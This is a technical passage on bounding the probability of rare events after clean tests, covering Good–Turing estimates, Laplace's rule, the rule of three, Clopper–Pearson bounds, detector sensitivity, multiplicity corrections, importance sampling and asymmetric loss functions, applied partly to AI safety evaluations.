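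The total probability of all unseen tokens limits the probability of any one of them, but only loosely. *NOVA* (2026) puts the typical error of the Good–Turing estimate at around n^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors. For 65,536 draws that is 0.4%, or 256 times Laplace's estimate for a single event. The Good–Turing estimate is also zero whenever no output occurred exactly once. A yes-or-no test with no events and more than one trial always gives zero, because the only outcome seen is "no event" and it occurred n times.

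The answer also depends on which outputs count as the same. Almost every long output from a language model is unique word for word, so f₁/n would be close to 1 if only exact matches counted as the same. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) groups outputs by their wording. This leaves paraphrases separate and inflates f₁, so the paper treats its estimates as upper bounds.

Real text also breaks the assumption of independent draws. *Forking* (2026) used a Good–Turing formula to predict how often a context in new text would be followed by a token that had never followed it in the training text. For bigram contexts seen once in training, the formula predicted 69.9%, but the measured rate was 79.0%. As contexts became more common, the estimates closely followed the change in the measured rate but were consistently too low.

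### Replacing zero with one

Engineers have the same difficulty with equipment that has never failed. Breitung and Maes (2015), in *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data*, begin with a 2013 Canadian broadcast in which someone called the safety of a series of gas pipeline joints "absolute" because none had ever failed. They report that some analysts replace the zero with a one, which is easier to analyze and seems cautious. Others assume the next trial will fail, which gives an estimate of 1/(n + 1) after n trials without a failure.

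Breitung and Maes object that both habits erase the difference between a site with no failures and a site with one. If each site has 1,000 joints, replacing zero with one gives both a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and repair money may go to the wrong place. They recommend Laplace's rule, which gives 1/1,002 for the site with no failures and 2/1,002 for the other. The estimate for the first site barely changes, but the two estimates now differ because the same rule is applied to both sites.

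In 2021, staff of the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the country's nuclear regulator, submitted this paper and a second one on the same problem to a hearing on restarting reactors at the Bruce power station. In the second, *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events* (2011), Quigley and Revie also criticize analysts who switch methods only when the count is zero, and add that pretending one event occurred gives an overestimate of unknown size.

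Their alternative starts from the chance that a second test of the same size would have no more events than the first. They use the estimate of this chance that minimizes the worst-case squared error, and for large n this estimate is 2/3. After a clean test, solving (1 − q)^n = 2/3 gives q ≈ 0.41/n, which they simplify to 1/(2.5n). They also review a rule used in explosives testing, which sets the same chance at 1/2 and gives 0.69/n. The table compares these rules for a clean test of 65,536 trials.

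| Rule | Estimate | Times too high if p = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| Replace zero with one | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 15,000 |
| Laplace | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 15,000 |
| Explosives testing | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 11,000 |
| Krichevsky–Trofimov | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 7,600 |
| Quigley and Revie | 6.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 6,200 |

Quigley and Revie call the larger estimates overly conservative, but the estimates in the table differ by at most a factor of 2.5. They are all within a factor of about 1.6 of the true probability if p is 10⁻⁵, but thousands of times too high if p is 10⁻⁹, in which case switching rules hardly helps.

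### Priors built from similar events

A much smaller estimate needs information from outside the test, usually from similar events. Breitung and Maes suggest sharing evidence among pipeline sites. *Distribution Estimation with Side Information* (2026) applies a related idea to language, using what is known about words' meanings to improve estimates for infrequent words.

As an example, Winkler and colleagues estimate the risk of a serious reaction to a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan. An old agent causes serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 people, and the new one has caused none in 167 patients. They set the prior mean for the new agent at the old rate, 0.15%, and assume a 95% chance that the new rate is below 0.75%. A Beta(0.042, 27.96) prior fits these judgments and gives a posterior mean of 0.022%. Laplace's rule would give 0.59%.

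That answer depends heavily on details that the two judgments do not determine. A Beta(0.224, 149) prior fits the judgments equally well and gives 0.071%, more than three times as much. The median risk is roughly 10⁻⁹ under the first prior and about 1 in 5,000 under the second. Someone who had thought only about the mean and the upper end could easily pick either prior without noticing this difference.

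The weight given to the old evidence matters even more. If the prior mean stays at 0.15% but the prior counts as only one earlier patient, the posterior mean is 0.0009%. If it counts as 5,000 patients, the posterior mean is 0.145%, about 160 times higher. Quigley and Revie warn that experts must state their prior before they see the results, since otherwise there is nothing left to update, and that judging very small probabilities is hard for anyone.

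The same approach could work for language models. Suppose a developer has measured many comparable events and found their probabilities spread evenly over orders of magnitude from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵. This distribution has the shape of the prior with a = 0, but its limits make the total weight finite. Before any test, the mean for a new comparable event is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. After 65,536 trials with no events, it is 8.5 × 10⁻⁷, about 18 times lower than Laplace's estimate. Almost all of the difference from Laplace's estimate comes from the comparison events, because the clean test lowered the mean by only 22%. The estimate also depends on the new event being comparable. If its true probability is 10⁻³, the test will almost certainly produce the event and expose the mistake. If its true probability is 10⁻¹², no number of clean trials will bring the estimate below 10⁻⁹.

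## Upper confidence bounds and the rule of three

After a clean test, a pseudocount estimate depends almost entirely on the pseudocount. An upper confidence bound doesn't require choosing one, because it is the largest p for which a clean test would not be surprising. It limits p without estimating it, so after 65,536 clean trials the 95% limit is 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, whether p is 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻²⁰.

### The exact bound

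The chance of a clean test, (1 − p)^n, falls as p rises. The exact 95% bound U is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − U)^n = 0.05, which gives U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Any p above U would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time. When n is large, U is small, so

U ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 2.996/n.

Rounding 2.996 up to 3 gives the rule of three. For 65,536 clean trials, the exact bound is 4.571 × 10⁻⁵ and the rule of three gives 4.578 × 10⁻⁵.

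Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published the general method in 1934. After k events, the bound is the value of U at which the chance of seeing k or fewer events is 5%:

Σ C(n, j) · U^j · (1 − U)^(n − j) = 0.05,

where the sum runs over j from 0 to k. With k = 0 only one term remains, and it is the equation above. For rare events, the solutions are very nearly constants divided by n:

| Events in n trials | 95% bound | 97.5% bound | 99% bound |
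|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3.7/n | 4.6/n |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 5.6/n | 6.6/n |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 7.2/n | 8.4/n |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 8.8/n | 10.0/n |

The first event raises the 95% bound by 58% but doubles Laplace's estimate. After ten events the bound is 17/n, only 1.7 times the naive estimate.

The 97.5% column matters because many programs report a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. With no events, the lower end is zero and cannot be too high, so the interval has 97.5% confidence, as GraphPad's *The meaning of "95% confidence" when the numerator is zero* explains. Breitung and Maes call the two-sided interval too large for this reason. Two reports on the same test with no events can therefore give "95%" upper limits that differ by 23%.

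The usual textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, does not work when no events have been observed, because the estimated standard error is then zero and the interval shrinks to the single point zero. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), written for emergency physicians, recommends exact binomial calculations when events are few or absent.

### How the rule spread

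The rule became widely known through Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" Their examples included a still-perfect surgical record, an airline that had never had a fatality, and a new contrast agent that Winkler and colleagues later analyzed. None of the 167 patients given the agent had a reaction, so the rule gives an upper bound of 1.8% on its reaction rate, 12 times the old agent's rate. Showing that the new agent was no worse would have taken about 2,000 patients without a reaction.

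Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, presented the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths or even zero complications for new keyhole operations. They collected published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder removals, none of which reported a major blood-vessel injury that caused a patient to lose a limb or die. The rule of three gave upper limits on the risk ranging from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, which correspond to series of about 750 and 25 operations. One of the series had described keyhole surgery as the method of choice for removing an appendix, the kind of statement that Eypasch and colleagues called premature or even irresponsible when it rests on a single study.

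Jovanovic and Levy (1997) examined the rule's derivation, its accuracy in small samples and its Bayesian counterparts. Browne and Eddings returned to the rule in separate letters in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies* (2002). Browne calculated that 3/n is 7.8% too high at n = 20 and about 2% too high at n = 80, and proposed 3/(n + 1.7), which stays within about 1% of the exact bound from n = 3 upwards. This correction is negligible for tests large enough to be informative about rare failures.

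Browne made a more serious slip in his letter by giving the exact bound as 1 − 0.95^(1/n), and Winkler corrected it in his reply. Browne's formula gives the p at which a clean test has a 95% chance of happening, about 0.05/n, which is 58 times lower than the correct bound.

### What "95% confident" means

The 95% means that if testers repeated the same test many times and computed a Clopper–Pearson bound each time, the bound would lie above p in at least 95% of the tests, whatever p was. When p is below 2.996/n, the bound always lies above it, because the method never gives a value below 2.996/n.

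After a particular clean test, the probability that p is below the bound need not be 95%, because the share of clean tests with a correct bound can be anything from 0 to 100%, depending on the models tested. If every model a laboratory tests has p = 5 × 10⁻⁵, slightly above the bound for 65,536 clean trials, about 3.8% of the tests come out clean, and all of those give a wrong bound. If every model instead has p = 10⁻⁹, nearly all tests come out clean and every bound is right.

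Quigley and Revie object to switching methods after a clean test, and they extend this objection to confidence bounds. An analyst who computes a bound only after a clean test will always report the same number for a given n, so they find it unclear what the 95% refers to. Eddings's letter interprets the bound without repeated tests. The chance of a clean test is (1 − p)^n, which is 1 if p = 0, so the 95% bound is the value of p that makes a clean test 20 times less likely than it would be if the event were impossible. Statisticians who prefer this approach usually use a factor of 8 or 32 instead of 20, which gives 2.1/n or 3.5/n.

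A direct statement about the probability of p needs a prior. With a uniform prior and no events, the posterior chance that p exceeds U is (1 − U)^(n + 1). Setting this to 5% gives

U = 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)),

which is exactly the confidence bound after one more clean trial. Jovanovic and Levy approximate it as 3/(n + 1). In the contrast-agent example, the two versions of the rule give 1.786% and 1.796%. Anyone who really held the uniform prior could say that p has a 95% chance of being below the limit, and would also find the limit the best number to report if underestimates cost 19 times as much as overestimates of the same size.

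This agreement depends on the prior. The Jeffreys prior gives 1.9/n. With the informative prior from the contrast-agent example, Winkler and colleagues got a 95% limit of 0.11%, about one-sixteenth of the rule-of-three limit. Their limit stayed below about 0.4% for every weight they gave the old evidence. Someone who expected failure rates near 10⁻⁹ was already almost certain before the test that p was below 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, so the 95% figure understates that certainty.

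An upper bound can also mislead when someone uses it as an estimate in a further calculation. Winkler and colleagues became interested in the problem when Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening program, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using 3/13,000 as the test's false-positive rate gave her less than a 2% chance of having the disorder, while using their posterior mean of 1/14,000 gave 5.3%. The upper bound was not a cautious choice here, because a higher false-positive rate makes the illness look less likely.

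### What a small bound costs

To bring the 95% bound down to a target η, a tester needs

n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − η) ≈ 3/η

clean trials. That is 299 trials for a bound of 1% and 2,995 for 1 in 1,000. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives the latter figure for software that reads financial documents, as an example of what a company might require before it lets the software work without human review. Ruling out p above 10⁻⁶ takes three million clean trials, and ruling out p above 10⁻⁹ takes three billion. At ten runs a second, these would take about three and a half days and nine and a half years.

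Publicly available safety tests are far smaller. Kaur calculates that if a model gives no harmful answers to AdvBench's 520 prompts, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or 1 in 174. The largest of the eight test sets in Kaur's review has 2,100 prompts, so the lowest bound it can give is 0.14%.

The trials must also produce no events, which is not certain even when p is well below the target. If p is 10⁻⁷, three million trials have a 26% chance of producing at least one event. The bound is then at least 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, so the test fails to rule out 10⁻⁶. A tester can allow for one event by planning 4.7 million trials from the start. Adding the extra 1.7 million only after seeing an event raises the error rate. If p is exactly 10⁻⁶, a tester who adds trials this way will wrongly pass the model 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

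Watching a clean run and stopping at any moment does no such harm. If the true rate is p, a bound of 3/n is too low only when the run has lasted more than 3/p trials without an event, and the chance of a run that long is about 5%. Stopping earlier makes a bound that is too low even less likely. In a simulation by the blog Decision Science News that stopped halfway to the first defect, almost all the bounds were above the true rate, compared with 99.8% in theory.

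Breaking a failure into steps can greatly reduce the testing needed to establish a low upper bound. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) study AI agents that must pass a series of milestones to complete a dangerous task. Testers start the agent at each milestone and record whether it gets past. If the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones, the 97.5% upper confidence bound on its chance of passing all four in a row is about 6 × 10⁻⁵, which corresponds to an 8.8% chance at every milestone. Forty failed attempts at the whole task would give a bound of 8.8% at the same confidence level.

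This gain depends on whether a failure erases the agent's progress. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the same record bounds its chance of completing the task at 1% over 169 attempts at individual milestones. If the agent keeps its progress, that bound holds for only 10 attempts. The method also assumes that the agent's chance at each milestone never exceeds the tested one, whatever happened earlier, and the tests do not check this. Suppose a hidden condition holds in 1 campaign in 1,000 and makes every attempt succeed. Tests of two milestones would each show a success rate of 1 in 1,000, and multiplying them would give one in a million, but the agent would pass both milestones in 1 campaign in 1,000.

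### Dependent trials

The formula (1 − p)^n treats each trial as a separate chance to see the event. Kaur points out that authors of safety tests often write prompts from a modest number of templates, so prompts from the same family tend to succeed or fail together. The standard correction divides n by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the average family size and ρ is the correlation within a family. For 520 prompts in 52 families of ten, with ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. This leaves 274 effective trials and raises the bound from 0.57% to 1.1%.

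Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends modeling the dependence directly, for example by giving each family its own failure rate, drawn from a Beta distribution. With the same numbers, that model gives a bound of about 0.8%. If ρ were 1, each family would count as a single trial and the bound would be 5.6%. Testers seldom report ρ, and it can't be estimated from a test with no failures, because all the results are the same.

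Adaptive attacks are an extreme case. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last reply, has run one trial by Kaur's count. If that campaign fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance that such a campaign succeeds is 95%. Ten failed campaigns, each started from scratch, lower the bound to 26%.

### Failures that the detector misses

A test can also show no failures because the detector missed them. If the detector flags each failure with probability s, a trial produces a flagged failure with probability s·p. A test with no flags therefore bounds s·p at 3/n and p at 3/(s·n). A detector that catches 80% of failures gives a bound of 3/(0.8n) = 3.75/n, so the tester needs 25% more trials to get the same bound as with a perfect detector.

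Veterinary researchers make this correction routinely, because a country that wants to regain its official disease-free status after an outbreak has to prove an absence with imperfect tests. The formulas for this purpose in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* all allow for missed infections. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection* also includes false alarms, making the chance of a positive result

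p·s + (1 − p)(1 − c),

where c is the share of uninfected animals that test negative. False alarms can only add flags, so 3/(s·n) remains a valid bound if no flags appear. They do make a test without flags unlikely. A detector with one false alarm per 10,000 harmless outputs would raise about 300 in three million trials, and someone would have to review them all.

The 80% figure is usually an estimate too. If the detector caught 8 of 10 known failures, the 95% lower confidence bound on s is only 49%, which gives an upper bound on p of 6.1/n. Each bound can be wrong 5% of the time, so the combined confidence is only guaranteed to be at least 90%. The ten known failures may also have been easier to recognize than those nobody has seen yet.

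### Many targets at once

Wu and Hilton's experiments covered many rare tokens at a time, and a tester may want to use the same n trials to bound the probability of each of 256 tokens. If each token had a probability just above 3/n, about 13 of them would fail to appear, and the rule of three would give each of those 13 an upper bound of 3/n, which is below its true probability.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% error among the targets. With M targets, the bound for each is

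ln(M/0.05)/n,

which is 8.5/n for 256 targets. With 65,536 trials, that is 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ each. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, describe this as a rule of three adjusted for multiplicity. The price is modest because the constant grows with the logarithm of M, and the same runs serve every target. Bounding all 256 tokens at 10⁻⁶ takes 8.5 million clean trials, less than three times as many as for one token.

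Only the targets that did not appear need a zero-event bound, but Colombi and colleagues warn that correcting for those targets alone breaks the guarantee, because the data determine which ones they are. Suppose that 256 targets occur independently, each with probability 5/n. On average, about 1.7 of them go unseen. If exactly one does, correcting for one target gives a bound of 3/n, which is below the true 5/n. This method gives at least one bound that is too low in about 82% of tests. Correcting for all 256 targets gives a bound of 8.5/n, which is always high enough in this example.

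In the worst case, a better formula could improve very little on the Bonferroni correction. If all 256 targets share one probability and occur independently, the exact bound is 8.52/n, compared with 8.54/n from Bonferroni. Colombi and colleagues also derive bounds that adapt to the observed counts and can be tighter when many of the targets have appeared often.

The same correction applies when a tester tries many rules and keeps the best one. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a system that decides which of an image classifier's answers to accept, splits its allowed 5% chance of a false conclusion across 315 tests. To show that the error rate among accepted answers is below 5%, it needs at least 171 accepted answers with no errors, whereas a single test would need 59.

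Adding separate bounds together can instead overstate the risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* objects that combining several rule-of-three figures gives a result more pessimistic than the stated 5% level. For example, adding bounds of 3/n for each of 256 tokens gives 768/n. But if the concern is that any of the tokens might appear, the tester can count that as one event, and a test in which none appears bounds its probability at 3/n.

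### Test inputs unlike real ones

A test with no failures bounds the failure rate only for inputs like those in the test. As Kaur proves, if all the failures lie in a set of inputs that the test almost never draws but users send almost all the time, the test can find none even when the failure rate in use is close to 1. Kaur also found that prompts in two public tests resembled one another 3.1 to 3.5 times as much as they resembled 9,089 real user queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how much the tests differ from actual attacks.

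A bound for real use needs a link between the two distributions, and importance sampling makes the link explicit. Let P(x) be the probability of input x in the original distribution and S(x) its probability in the distribution from which the tester samples. The weight of x is w(x) = P(x)/S(x). Summing over the inputs that trigger the event,

p = Σ P(x) = Σ w(x) · S(x) ≤ W · Σ S(x),

where W is the largest weight any input can have. The last sum is the chance that one sampled input triggers the event. If none of n sampled inputs does, the rule of three bounds that chance at 3/n, and so

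p ≤ 3W/n

with 95% confidence. The inequality cannot be improved without knowing more about the triggering inputs, because all of them might have the largest weight. If the weights have no known maximum, the absence of hits gives no bound at all.

The largest weight, W, is at least 1 because the weights average 1 over the sampling distribution. With no hits, the upper bound based on W is therefore at least as high as the bound from naive sampling with the same n, and it can be much higher. Suppose an input has 20 tokens and the sampling method can halve the probability of a token at each position. An input whose probability is halved at every position has a weight of 2²⁰, about a million. With 65,536 samples and no hits, the bound is then 48, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Importance sampling helps only when it finds hits or when the tester can show that every triggering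 input has a small weight. If every triggering input were at least 1,000 times more common under the sampling distribution than under the original one, the bound would fall to 0.003/n.

Testers can cap the weights by drawing from the original distribution half the time. Then S(x) is at least half P(x) for every input, so no weight can exceed 2, and a test with no hits gives a bound of 6/n. The n/2 draws from the original distribution alone would give the same bound.

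## Two ways to penalize underestimates more heavily

An upper confidence bound guards against underestimates by giving a deliberately high number. A loss function can also discourage them by penalizing an estimate that is too low more than one that is too high. Some asymmetric losses are proper, so the best report is still the mean of the forecaster's beliefs about p, and only the penalties for errors change. Others make a higher number the best report, though their formulas can look very similar.

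### How unequal Itakura–Saito loss is

Itakura–Saito loss, p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, has the following values:

| Size of the error | Loss if q is too low | Loss if q is too high | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 1.6 |
| Factor of 10 | 6.70 | 1.40 | 4.8 |
| Factor of 100 | 94.4 | 3.6 | 26 |
| Factor of 1,000 | 992 | 5.9 | 168 |

If an estimate is m times too low, the loss is m − ln m − 1, which is nearly proportional to m when m is large. If it is m times too high, the loss is 1/m + ln m − 1, which grows only with the logarithm of m. An estimate a million times too high has a loss of 12.8, about the same as one 17 times too low.

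For small errors, underestimates and overestimates receive almost the same penalty. The loss for an estimate 1.1 times too low is only about 7% higher than for one 1.1 times too high, and both losses are close to half the squared error in log space. The choice between the two formulas therefore matters mainly when the estimator is bad.

### Raising the price of an error

Itakura–Saito loss penalizes underestimates more heavily than overestimates, but because it is proper, a forecaster has no reason to report more than the mean. This is because every loss of this kind is a mixture of simple elementary losses, one for each threshold θ, as *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) shows.

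Suppose a precaution costs a fraction θ of the harm it would prevent. It is worth taking if the probability p of the harm is above θ, and someone who relies on the estimate q takes it if q is above θ. If θ lies between p and q, they make the wrong choice and lose |p − θ|, as a fraction of the harm. Otherwise they lose nothing. For someone unsure of p, the precaution is worth taking exactly when the mean of their beliefs about p is above θ. Reporting the mean therefore leads to the best choice at every θ, so it also minimizes the expected value of any weighted sum of these losses over θ.

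Itakura–Saito loss gives each threshold a weight of 1/θ². For an estimate below the truth,

∫ (p − θ)/θ² dθ = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

where the integral runs from q to p. The same formula results when q is above p. An underestimate costs more because it leads to wrong choices at low thresholds, where the weight is greatest.

Other weights give other prices. Equal weights give half the squared error. A weight of 1/θ gives

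p ln(p/q) − p + q,

under which an estimate ten times too high costs 6.70p and one ten times too low costs 1.40p, the reverse of the Itakura–Saito penalties apart from the factor p. For small probabilities this is almost exactly the KL loss that information theorists use to choose pseudocounts, which is why an estimate of 10⁻¹² for an event with p = 10⁻⁹ did so well there. For a forecaster who thinks that p is equally likely to be 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹, the best report is 5 × 10⁻⁶ under all three losses.

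Many asymmetric losses pull the best forecast away from the mean, but proper ones do not. Nearly all proper losses are asymmetric in some way, because squared error is the only one that stays the same when the forecast and the truth change places. Patton (2014), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, points out that economists have generally assumed that any asymmetric loss must bias the best forecast. This is a key theme of *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* (1997), for example.

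The choice of loss can change which of two imperfect estimators ranks higher. Suppose estimator A always reports a tenth of the true probability p and estimator B always reports 20 times p. Under Itakura–Saito loss, A has a loss of 6.70 and B has a loss of 2.05, so B ranks higher. Under the loss with weight 1/θ, A has a loss of 1.40p and B has a loss of 16.0p, so A ranks higher. Both losses are proper, and a perfect estimator would beat A and B under either.

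Patton shows that every proper loss ranks two forecasters the same way if both use correct models without estimation error and one knows everything the other knows. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking can depend on the loss. He found such a reversal in forecasts of US inflation. A survey of professional forecasters was slightly more accurate than a survey of consumers under squared error, but the order switched under a proper loss that penalized errors in one direction more heavily. He concludes that asking for the mean is not enough and that forecasters need to know the exact loss in advance.

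Estimators of rare events do not reliably meet any of Patton's conditions, so their rankings can reverse in the same way. If one estimator has a lower average loss than another at every threshold, it also has a lower average loss under every proper loss. Neither A nor B has a lower average loss at every threshold, because A leads to wrong choices only at thresholds below p, and B only at thresholds above it.

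### Moving the best report

A simple way to punish underestimates would be to multiply the Itakura–Saito loss by 19 whenever q is below p. This looks like a change in price, but it also moves the best report. Gneiting proved that multiplying one side of a proper loss by a constant makes the best report an expectile, a number at which the average shortfall and the average excess balance after the same weighting. For the forecaster who gives even odds to 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, the best report q satisfies

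19 × (10⁻⁵ − q) = q − 10⁻⁹,

which gives 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 5 × 10⁻⁶. Itakura–Saito loss avoids this because its inequality comes from weights on thresholds, which do not depend on whether the estimate is too high or too low.

The best-known loss that moves the report is pinball loss. It is proportional to the size of the error, but with a different rate on each side. With a cost ratio of 19 to 1, it equals

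- 0.95 × (p − q) if q is too low, and
- 0.05 × (q − p) if q is too high.

Raising the report by a tiny amount δ saves 0.95δ if p is above q and costs 0.05δ if p is below it. The forecaster should keep raising q until these balance on average, which happens when

0.95 × Pr(p > q) = 0.05 × Pr(p < q),

or Pr(p < q) = 0.95. The best report is therefore the 95% upper limit of the forecaster's beliefs. In general, if underestimates cost r times as much as overestimates of the same size, the best report is the quantile at r/(r + 1). Equal costs give the median.

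After n trials with no failures, and with a uniform prior, the best report is about ln(1 + r)/n, where r is the penalty per unit of underestimation divided by the penalty per unit of overestimation. A ratio of 19 gives the rule of three, 3/n. The best report rises slowly as r increases. A ratio of a million gives 13.8/n, less than five times the rule of three. The posterior mean, about 1/n, is the best report when r is only about 1.7.

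Pinball loss measures errors as differences, so the most probable events dominate its average, as they do under squared error. Taking logarithms of p and q removes that problem without changing the best report, because the 95% limit of ln p is the logarithm of the 95% limit of p. Under squared error, taking logarithms moves the best report from the mean to the geometric mean. However, a zero estimate, which has a pinball loss of 0.95p on the ordinary scale, has an infinite loss on the logarithmic scale.

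A quantile can be unaffected by a serious possibility. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 1% chance that p = 10⁻⁵ and a 99% chance that p = 10⁻⁹. The 95% limit is then 10⁻⁹, although the mean is about 100 times higher. A loss that penalizes underestimates 19 times as heavily as overestimates therefore gives a much lower best report here than a proper loss does.

### LINEX loss

A different asymmetric loss comes from Hal Varian, an economist who introduced it in 1975 in a paper on assessing the value of real estate. It combines a linear and an exponential term, hence its name, LINEX:

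e^(aΔ) − aΔ − 1,

where Δ is the error and a sets the asymmetry. When a is positive, the loss grows almost exponentially as Δ rises above zero and almost linearly as Δ falls below it. Zellner (1986), in *Biased Predictors, Rationality and the Evaluation of Forecasts*, derived the best report for it. He defined Δ as the forecast minus the truth, so a positive a penalized forecasts that were too high.

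To penalize underestimates of a small probability instead, we can set Δ = ln p − ln q. Then e^(aΔ) is (p/q)^a, and the loss becomes

(p/q)^a − a ln(p/q) − 1.

With a = 1 this is exactly Itakura–Saito loss. For any other positive a, write E[·] for the mean over the forecaster's beliefs. The expected loss from reporting q is

E[p^a]/q^a + a ln q − a E[ln p] − 1.

Its derivative with respect to q is

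(a/q) × (1 − E[p^a]/q^a),

which is negative when q^a is below E[p^a] and positive when it is above. The best report is therefore

q = (E[p^a])^(1/a),

which mathematicians call a power mean. As a approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, and the loss becomes proportional to log-space squared error. At a = 1 it is the ordinary mean. As a grows, it approaches the largest value of p that the forecaster thinks possible, however unlikely that value is.

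The table shows the best report for two forecasters. One considers probabilities of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ equally likely, and the other gives 10⁻⁵ only a 1% chance.

| Loss | Best report, even odds | Best report, 1% chance of 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Log-space squared error | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Itakura–Saito (LINEX, a = 1) | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| LINEX, a = 2 | 7.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| LINEX, a = 5 | 8.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
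| LINEX, a = 10 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Pinball, 19 to 1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |

With even odds, every loss in the table except log-space squared error gives a report within a factor of two of the worst case. Their reports differ much more in the 1% column, where LINEX with a = 5 gives a report 4,000 times higher than pinball loss does.

Raising a also increases the penalty for errors very quickly. At a = 2, the penalty is 94.4 for an estimate ten times too low and 3.6 for one ten times too high, the same as for errors of a factor of 100 under Itakura–Saito loss. At a = 5, the penalties are about 100,000 and 10.5. But after a clean test with a uniform prior, the best report is only 2.6/n at a = 5 and almost exactly 3/n at a = 6. So a person using LINEX loss would have to penalize underestimates extremely heavily to arrive at the rule of three.

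The report moves further when the forecaster is more uncertain. If the forecaster's beliefs about ln p follow a normal distribution with variance v, then by Zellner's result the best report is e^(av/2) times the geometric mean. Suppose the standard deviation is ln 10, which puts p within a factor of ten of the geometric mean about two-thirds of the time. The best report is then 14 times the geometric mean at a = 1 and 201 times at a = 2. A forecaster who knew p exactly would report p under any of these losses.

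A probability that has been deliberately raised to avoid underestimation is hard to interpret. Zellner described forecasters who nearly all underestimated inflation and mostly overestimated real economic growth. He argued that their past errors alone could not show whether they were irrational, had faced an unusual period or had biased their forecasts on purpose because one kind of error was worse for them. A reported probability of 4 × 10⁻⁶ is similarly ambiguous. It could be the mean of someone's beliefs, or a raised estimate from the forecaster in the table whose mean is 10⁻⁷. Over a billion uses, the first reading implies about 4,000 expected events and the second about 100. Whether or not testers should publish such conservative numbers, readers need to know if a number is a mean or a raised estimate.

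### Weights that depend on the truth

Weighting the loss can also change the best report unintentionally. Someone who cares most about the rarest failures might multiply each event's loss by 1/p, so that an error at p = 10⁻⁹ counts 10,000 times as much as an error of the same ratio at p = 10⁻⁵. Parulekar and Liu offer this kind of weight as an option. They argue that it does not encourage misstated probabilities, because it does not depend on the estimate and the loss is still lowest when every estimate equals the truth.

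That is correct if the estimator can find the truth. Gneiting proved that, for an uncertain forecaster, weighting a loss by a function of the truth changes the best report in the same way as reweighting the forecaster's beliefs by that function. With weights of 1/p, even odds between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ become odds of 10,000 to 1 in favor of 10⁻⁹. The best report under weighted Itakura–Saito loss then falls from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁹, which is 2,500 times smaller, even though the weight was meant to give rare catastrophes more importance.

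### Why a proper loss can reward inflated estimates

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters the best expected score when they report their actual beliefs, but it does not guarantee a good score for an estimator whose errors are evenly balanced. Suppose an estimator returns the true p multiplied by a random factor whose natural logarithm is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation ln 10 (about 2.30). Half the estimates are too low and half too high, and about two-thirds are within a factor of ten of the truth.

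For this distribution, the average of p/q is e^(σ²/2), where σ = ln 10, which comes to 14.2. The average of ln(p/q) is 0, so the expected Itakura–Saito loss is 14.2 − 0 − 1 = 13.2. Now multiply every estimate by a constant c. The expected loss becomes

14.2/c + ln c − 1,

which is lowest at c = 14.2, where it equals ln 14.2, or 2.65. Making every estimate 14 times higher cuts the loss by 80%.

The gain comes from making the worst underestimates rarer. About half of the average of p/q comes from the 1% of estimates that are more than 200 times too low. In a benchmark of 256 tokens, that is two or three tokens, so an estimator's score can depend heavily on those few. Multiplying by 14 makes extreme underestimates much rarer, though it still leaves about one estimate in eight below the truth.

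The table adds a third version of the same estimator, scaled down so that its average over many runs is exactly p.

| Version of the estimator | Median estimate | Expected Itakura–Saito loss | Expected log-space squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased (average equals p) | 14 times too low | 197 | 12.3 |
| Unscaled (median equals p) | Equal to p | 13.2 | 5.3 |
| Multiplied by 14.2 | 14 times too high | 2.65 | 12.3 |

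The unbiased version does worst by far. As with naive sampling, its average is right only because of occasional huge overestimates. Parulekar and Liu write that a proper loss rewards an "unbiased best estimate". This is true if "unbiased" refers to the mean of someone's beliefs about p, but not in the usual statistical sense, where repeated estimates average out to p.

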